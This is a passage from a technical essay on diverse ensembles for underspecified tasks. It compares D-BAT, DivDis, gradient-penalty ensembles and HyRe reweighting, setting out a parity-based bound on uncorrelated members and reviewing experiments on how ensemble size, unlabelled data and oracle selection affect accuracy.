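D-BAT turns the second model's line by 180° only if the disagreement term outweighs the loss on the labelled data, because the opposite of the first model gets every training label wrong. If the second model had to fit all the training labels, its line could turn by at most 90°, and maximizing disagreement would lead to the right rule in both rows. The weight α therefore matters more when the unlabelled data include many inputs like the training ones.

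Pagliardini and colleagues had argued that mutual information is the wrong measure because it is at its maximum when two models always disagree. Their objection holds for cows and camels when the unlabelled data contains only mixed inputs. The animal and ground rules are then exact opposites, so DivDis penalises the pair that D-BAT's theorem selects. When all four kinds of photograph appear in equal numbers, the two rules are independent and the penalty is zero. Users of either method need to know roughly how often the features conflict in the unlabelled data, which is hard to know before finding the features.

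### How long a search for uncorrelated predictions can run

Suppose that every pattern of k features is equally common and that each new member must fit the training data and be uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. The search can still find far more than k members. An *odd parity* is a rule that uses an odd number of the features and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. It outputs 0 for the all-0 pattern and 1 for the all-1 pattern, so it fits the training data. Any two different odd parities are uncorrelated, because some feature belongs to only one of them and changing that feature changes only that parity's output. In each pair of patterns that differ only in that feature, the two parities therefore agree on one pattern and disagree on the other.

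Half of all subsets have an odd number of features, so there are 2^(k−1) odd parities. For ten features that makes 512 members, of which ten are the single features. No set can be larger, by the same argument that limited the number of truth-like directions:

1. Write each hypothesis as a list of 2^k outputs, using +1 and −1. Its squared length is 2^k.
2. Let D be the list with +1 for the all-1 pattern, −1 for the all-0 pattern and 0 elsewhere. Its squared length is 2.
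3. Every consistent hypothesis has an inner product of 2 with D, so the part of D along that hypothesis has a squared length of 4/2^k.
4. For N orthogonal hypotheses, these add up to at most 2, so N is at most 2^(k−1).

Simplicity bias would probably lead a network to learn the single features long before a parity of seven or nine of them. But the condition provides no reason to stop the search after the tenth member, and no way to identify the remaining 502 as artificial.

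The condition doesn't even determine which rules the search finds. For three features the maximum is four members, and at least two quite different sets reach it:

| Set | Rule | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First | x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First | x₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First | Odd parity of all three | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
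| Second | Contrary of x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Contrary of x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | Contrary of x₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | Majority vote | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Any two rules in the same set agree on both training inputs and two of the six mixed inputs, which is half of the eight patterns. A search that starts with x₁ can never add the majority vote, because that vote agrees with each single feature on six of the eight patterns and is therefore correlated with it.

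An ensemble of single features thus contains neither the majority nor anything close to it. The gap widens with more features. A majority of nine agrees with each single feature on 64% of patterns, and none of the other 247 odd parities of nine features does better. Even the longest possible search of this kind, which yields 256 members, would not find the majority, though a person might well consider it the most natural hypothesis.

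### Recombining the members

The members can still serve as building blocks. Teney and colleagues suggested in 2021 that future methods could learn a "basis" of elemental predictors, encouraging them to be sparse or to complement one another, and then search for the best combination. They had noticed that with too few members, a member may mix reliable and misleading features, and with too many, several members may each implement only part of a reliable solution. Combining members could fix the second problem by joining these parts.

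Their 2022 method partly achieves this. After training, someone selects members that seem to use good features, for instance by using a small set of labelled inputs from new conditions, and the method distils those features into a single model. Xu and Zheng describe a more general separation, in which a system learns features once and then assembles them into different predictors without retraining. But the learned features capture the statistical dependence in a given data distribution, so if there is complete redundancy, the distribution would again have to include mixed inputs.

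The three members a, b and c show what recombination can do. None of them is a single feature, but

⅔a + ⅔b − ⅓c = x₁,

and similar sums give x₂ and x₃. The plain average of the three is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3, which is the majority vote if the threshold is ½. This works only with the members' scores. If each member first turns its score into a label, they become the three contrary rules, and a vote among those labels gives the opposite of the majority on every mixed input.

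The rule for combining the members determines which hypotheses the ensemble can express, although no rule can recover a feature that no member uses. A weighted sum of x₁, x₂ and x₃ with a threshold can give their AND (a sum above 2.5), OR (above 0.5) or majority (above 1.5), but not the odd parity of all three.

Ten members that each use one feature can represent every consistent weighted vote of those ten features, and there are at least 2^43 such votes. Each hypothesis needs only its own ten weights and a threshold, not more members. Choosing the weights and threshold for an arbitrary vote takes at least 43 labels in the worst case, whereas four well-chosen labels are enough to pick one of the ten members.

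## What experiments on ensemble size have found

An ensemble of ten members that each use one feature is useful only if training can produce such members. In 2021, Teney and colleagues tested this on collages with four redundant features, one per block: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a small colour photograph. Each block shows one of two kinds of picture, and in the training data all four blocks predict the label. To find out which block a model relies on, the researchers randomised three blocks so that only the remaining one predicted the label. A model that ignores that block scores about 50%.

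The table gives the accuracy of the best member on each block, as a percentage averaged over five runs. The upper bound is the accuracy of the same small network when trained on images in which only that block predicted the label.

| Members | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary, different seeds | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 | 62.7 |
| 8 with gradient penalty | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 73.7 |
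| 16 with gradient penalty | 96.6 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 58.4 | 72.9 |
| 32 with gradient penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 76.9 |
| 64 with gradient penalty | 95.5 | 80.9 | 70.7 | 60.8 | 77.0 |
| 96 with gradient penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 78.5 |
| Upper bound | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 | 83.9 |

All 32 ensemble members trained without a penalty on similar input gradients relied on the digit. With the penalty, all five runs with 32 members produced models for each of the four blocks, and a model was usually good at only one block.

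Four members would be enough if each took a different block. In practice, eight members closed 52% of the gap between the ordinary ensemble and the upper bound, and 96 members closed 75%. The gap remains partly because members often rely on the same blocks. Even in large ensembles, more members relied on the digit or the clothing than on the other two blocks. The penalty reduces this problem of collecting features with unequal probabilities but doesn't remove it.

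The result that 16 members did no better than eight is weak evidence against larger ensembles. The whole drop comes from the house numbers, where accuracy with 16 members had a standard deviation of 10.3 points between runs. On clothing and photographs, the larger ensemble did better. When Lee and colleagues wrote their own version of the method, the average rose from 69.2% with eight members to 78.2% with 16.

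Teney and colleagues designed their 2022 follow-up, which adds the on-manifold penalty, to need fewer models. Methods that compare predictions on unlabelled data need even fewer.

### What two to five members can do

Lee and colleagues ran DivDis on the same collages with two and four heads. The average was 69.7% with two heads and 73.5% with four, the latter about the same as the gradient penalty with eight separate models. The four heads and their shared layers had 3,496 weights, and the eight models had 27,152. When Lee and colleagues made the gradient-penalty models share layers in the same way, even 32 of them learned to use only the digit.

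The comparison is not quite fair, because DivDis also had unlabelled collages in which the four blocks varied independently. In effect, it used information about which features can vary separately in place of some ensemble members. Its four heads also didn't find all four features. On the photograph block, the best head scored 53.4%, barely above chance, while the best of 96 gradient-penalty models scored 61.7%. Lee and colleagues call the correct number of heads crucial, but someone with real data would seldom know that number in advance.

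The gradient method was more sensitive to image size. On collages with twice the width and height, 16 models again found only the digit, while four DivDis heads averaged 72.9%.

Large ensembles do better on simple geometric tasks. The 20 DivDis heads on points in a square covered every line that fits the data, but those lines have only one free dimension.

Most evidence for small ensembles comes from pairs. Pagliardini and colleagues compared one ordinary model with the better of two D-BAT models, which they chose by accuracy on validation data. The unlabelled images came from the same distribution as the test images:

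| Data | Ordinary model | Better of two D-BAT models |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ten classes | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Digit with a coat or dress | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| Digit with a car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| Waterbirds, 95% on matching backgrounds | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% |

Office-Home contains pictures of 65 kinds of object in several styles. The models were trained on product pictures and clip art and were tested on ordinary photographs.

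The largest gains are on data where researchers deliberately made two features redundant. Pairs can also help with text. Lee and colleagues used a task in which a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and removed the training examples that broke the link between contradictions and words such as "never". An ordinary model scored 22.8% on the group of examples it handled worst, and the better of two DivDis heads scored 71.5%.

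Pagliardini and colleagues also plotted accuracy for ensembles of up to five members on Waterbirds and Office-Home. D-BAT ensembles were more accurate than ordinary ones on both, and the difference was clearer on Waterbirds. But averaging can raise an ensemble's accuracy by cancelling its members' separate errors, so these curves don't show whether the third, fourth and fifth members learned anything the first two hadn't.

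### From five members to 64

Benoit and colleagues tested this more directly by scoring individual members. They used a network whose pretraining (its earlier training on a large image collection) had given the second-best result with two members, and tested whether adding members could close the gap with the best pretraining. The table shows the accuracy of the newest member for D-BAT and of the best head for DivDis. The Waterbirds figures are for the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy, after training on data where the two always matched.

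| Task and method | 2 members | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 members, best pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, D-BAT | 57.1% | 45.0% | 45.5% | 44.5% | 67.7% |
| Waterbirds, DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9% | 62.6% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 79.2% |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 70.7% |

Increasing the ensemble from two members to five never raised the best accuracy by more than 2.3 points. Changing the pretrained network raised it by 10 to 21 points. The small rise for DivDis on Waterbirds is well within the variation between its three runs.

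On Office-Home, pretraining alone was enough to outperform the ensembles. One ordinary model that started from the best pretrained network reached 75.9%, above every member in the table that started from the second-best. On Waterbirds, no ordinary model exceeded 35.6% across ten choices of network and pretraining, so a good result required both suitable pretraining and a second member. The best pretrained network was also hard to choose in advance, because the one that did best on ImageNet fell well short of the best on both tasks.

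As Benoit and colleagues increased the number of DivDis heads to 64 on Waterbirds, the accuracy of the best head fell. They did not try this with D-BAT because it trains a separate network for each member, which would have required too much computation.

### Why the extra members may not help

One explanation is that these benchmarks contain too few features. Waterbirds has two by design, the bird and the background, so a third ensemble member has little left to learn. If so, accuracy should stop rising once the ensemble has enough members to cover all the features, and adding features should mean that more members are needed to reach that point. The collage results offer limited support for this prediction, since DivDis improved when it went from two heads to four. Adding a fifth and sixth block to the collages would be a better test.

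The Office-Home results are weak evidence either way about the effect of ensemble size. D-BAT's first model scored 61.2% and its second 61.9%. If even the second model learned almost nothing new, the fifth model's failure is to be expected.

Another possibility is that the images contain more features but the unlabelled data doesn't separate them. A model could recognise a waterbird by its bill, feet or plumage. If these always appear together in the unlabelled images, no method that compares predictions on those images can assign them to different members. If so, changing only the unlabelled data should change how many members are useful. The collages could be used to test this. If the four blocks vary independently, there are 2^4 − 2 = 14 kinds of mixed input. If the digit always matches the house number and the clothing always matches the photograph, there are only two kinds, and the extra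 members should stop helping even though the images still contain four features.

Benoit and colleagues showed that the unlabelled data strongly affects pairs. On images that combine a digit with a car or truck, moving away from the mixture that suited each method lowered accuracy by up to 30 points, and neither adding members nor changing the penalty strength made up for the loss. They also built a task in which three rules fit the training data. The task used photographs from ten classes, which the right rule divided into two sets of five. Of the other two rules, one was easier for a fully connected network to learn than the right rule, and the other was easier for an image network called ResNet-18. All three rules agreed on about 12,000 training images. On the unlabelled images, the right rule always disagreed with one of the other two rules and agreed with the other on half of the images.

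| Rule that the right one always contradicts | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The one that fully connected networks prefer | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one that ResNet-18 prefers | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The figures are test accuracies for D-BAT with two members. The method works if the first member learns the rule that always gives the opposite answer to the right one, because the second member then finds the right rule by disagreeing with the first. Otherwise, the second member reverses a rule that is unrelated to the right one and scores near chance. A third member would probably not help, because D-BAT's ideal third member is undecided wherever the first two disagree.

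DivDis has a similar limit when only two features vary. Suppose the four kinds of cow and camel photograph are equally common in the unlabelled data, one head uses the animal and another uses the ground. A third head has to fit the training data, but may do anything with a cow on sand or a camel on grass. Its mutual information with the other two, in bits, is:

| Third head on the two mixed inputs | With the animal head | With the ground head | Total |
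|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the animal head | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows the strict or the lenient rule | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Gives each label 50% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

The undecided head has the lowest total of all possible third heads. It agrees with each of the others on three quarters of the photographs, which gives 1 − H(¼) = 0.19 bits. So even a perfect optimiser would add only a third head that abstains here. An undecided member would also get about half of each mixed group right. The third, fourth and fifth D-BAT members on Waterbirds came close to this, scoring 44.5% to 45.5% on their worst group, but a member that relied partly on the bird and partly on the background could score the same.

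The remaining explanation is that training doesn't use extra members even when they have something to learn. Benoit and colleagues suspect this happens in DivDis with more than about eight heads, because its penalty is an average over all pairs of heads. With two heads, making them identical adds one bit to the penalty. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so one identical pair adds only about 0.0005 bits. The researchers suggest penalising the most similar pair instead. If training is the obstacle, a change like this should let large ensembles improve on the same data.

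The strength of the penalty may also matter. For natural images, Pagliardini and colleagues chose it using ensembles of two, and there is no reason to expect the same strength to suit ensembles of five.

The fall in accuracy at 64 heads looks like a failure of training, but a shortage of features could contribute to it. If only two independent features vary and 32 heads use each, 992 of the 2,016 pairs of heads use the same feature, and the average penalty is 0.49 bits. The heads can reduce this penalty by making less confident predictions or by fitting the labels less well, but either would make them worse. Calculating the lowest possible penalty for a task and checking whether training gets near it could help distinguish the two explanations. For two to five members on Waterbirds, a shortage of features seems to be a sufficient explanation. For 64, poor optimisation probably also contributes.

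### Picking the best member after the test

Most of these results use *oracle selection*, which means scoring every member on the test data and reporting the best score. This favours large ensembles, because the best of many scores tends to be higher than the best of a few, even when the extra members have learned nothing new.

Teney and colleagues trained models to recognise six activities in photographs where the activity and the place went together, such as climbing on rock. The test photographs showed the same activities in different places, such as climbing on ice.

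| Members | Average member | Whole ensemble | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 ordinary | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| 8 with gradient penalty | 64.9% | 65.9% | 66.8% |
| 64 with gradient penalty | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |

If the scores of the 64 penalised members follow a bell curve, the best of them would average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so the 2.7-point gap between the best member and the mean implies a standard deviation of about 1.15 points. The best of eight members would average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, or a score of 66.0%. Going from eight members to 64 should therefore add about 1.1 points through selection alone. The observed gain was 0.3 points, so these figures are no evidence that the other 56 members found a better hypothesis.

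This objection applies much less to the collages. The best of 32 ordinary members scored only 50.0% to 51.2% on the three blocks that they all ignored, so luck in the test contributed very little. The rise from 55.8% to 61.7% on the photograph block therefore reflects a difference in what the members learned.

Teney and colleagues defend oracle selection as a measure of what an ideal selection method could achieve. They add that researchers who publish a single model have often made a similar selection less openly, by discarding methods that did badly on the test set. They also checked whether a selected model did well on other data. They trained 64 models on cartoons, photographs and sketches, chose the one that did best on paintings, and tested it on a different collection of photographs. On a measure of how well the models recognised horses and people in these photographs, the best penalised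 model scored 79.7 and the best ordinary model 74.6, so the benefit of selection was not just luck on the paintings.

Someone who wants to use such an ensemble still needs labels to select a member. According to the bound for choosing among trained members, finding one within one percentage point of the best with 95% confidence takes up to 157,000 randomly chosen labels for 64 members and up to 115,000 for eight. The 0.3 points gained from the larger ensemble would hardly justify the extra labels.

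The results of Benoit and colleagues are more persuasive because they also used oracle selection, and their larger ensembles still did not outperform the smaller ones.

### A hundred heads and a few labels

A different approach keeps all the members and uses new labels to change how much each one counts. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, call their version HyRe. They attach 100 small heads to one pretrained network and give each head its own random prior function. When a few labelled examples from a new task arrive, each head gets a weight proportional to

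e^(−number of mistakes on those examples),

and the ensemble predicts with the weighted average. Nobody has to retrain the network.

Suppose one head suits a particular user perfectly and each of the others is wrong on 40% of that user's examples. The weight of the right head is then:

| Labelled examples | 10 heads | 100 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 45% | 7% |
| 10 | 86% | 36% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 97% |

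Five labels can identify the right head fairly well in a small ensemble, but in a large one they only shift the average. The larger ensemble needs more labels to do as well, but not ten times as many, because each extra mistake divides a head's weight by the same factor.

Lee and colleagues tested HyRe on reward models with two billion weights. The 100 heads added 550,000 weights, or 0.03%. They used RewardBench, a collection of 27 test sets covering conversation, safety and reasoning. The table gives overall accuracy for two pretrained reward models, with the stated number of labels for each test set.

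| Method | GRM-Gemma-2B | GRM-Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 84.5% | 88.4% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 84.5% | 87.1% |
| HyRe, 1 label | 85.3% | 86.5% |
| HyRe, 5 labels | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| HyRe, 10 labels | 87.2% | 89.7% |
| Best head, by oracle selection | 90.0% | 93.1% |

A plain average of 100 heads was no better than the original model, and for one of the two reward models it was worse. The gain came from the labels, but it was uneven. On the harder conversations, both reward models scored about 2.5 points lower with ten labels than they had originally.

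The last row suggests that the ensembles contained much better heads than those that could be found using ten labels, but some of the difference is probably luck. If a head is right 90% of the time, its score on a test set of 100 comparisons has a standard error of 3 points. The best of 100 such heads would score about 97% if their errors were independent. Luck contributes less when heads share a network, because they make many of the same errors, but it contributes more on the RewardBench sets that have fewer than 100 comparisons.

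Using many hypotheses suits the modeling of people's preferences, because different users can want different things and one training set mixes their preferences together. In a test with five kinds of user, HyRe improved average accuracy by 20% over the best earlier reward model of the same size.

One experiment in the paper used more than four redundant features. The inputs were lists of five numbers, all positive for one label and all negative for the other, so the sign of any one number predicted the training label. The test inputs mixed positive and negative numbers, and a randomly chosen linear rule determined their correct labels. Reweighting the ensemble worked better than training the network further when few labels were available, but further training overtook it with more labels because reweighting can only average the existing heads.

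HyRe helped little on four large collections of text and images with natural differences between training and test data. Training many heads gave slightly better results than ordinary training, but reweighting them added at most 0.1 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that the new data in these cases was not ambiguous in the relevant way. If all the heads do about equally well on a task, their mistakes give no reason to prefer one to another.

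They used 100 heads for their main results and did not report how accuracy changed with the number of heads, so the experiments can't show whether 20 would have done as well. The experiments do support the view that training limits the earlier methods. In their early trials, penalties for similarity often outweighed the training labels and produced members that were diverse but inaccurate, so they used random prior functions instead.

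A drawback of random variety is that nothing directs it towards the differences that matter. On tumour images from a new hospital, 100 heads with reweighting reached 75.2% accuracy. DivDis reached 90.4% on the same collection with two heads, trained to differ on 600,000 unlabelled images from outside the training hospitals.
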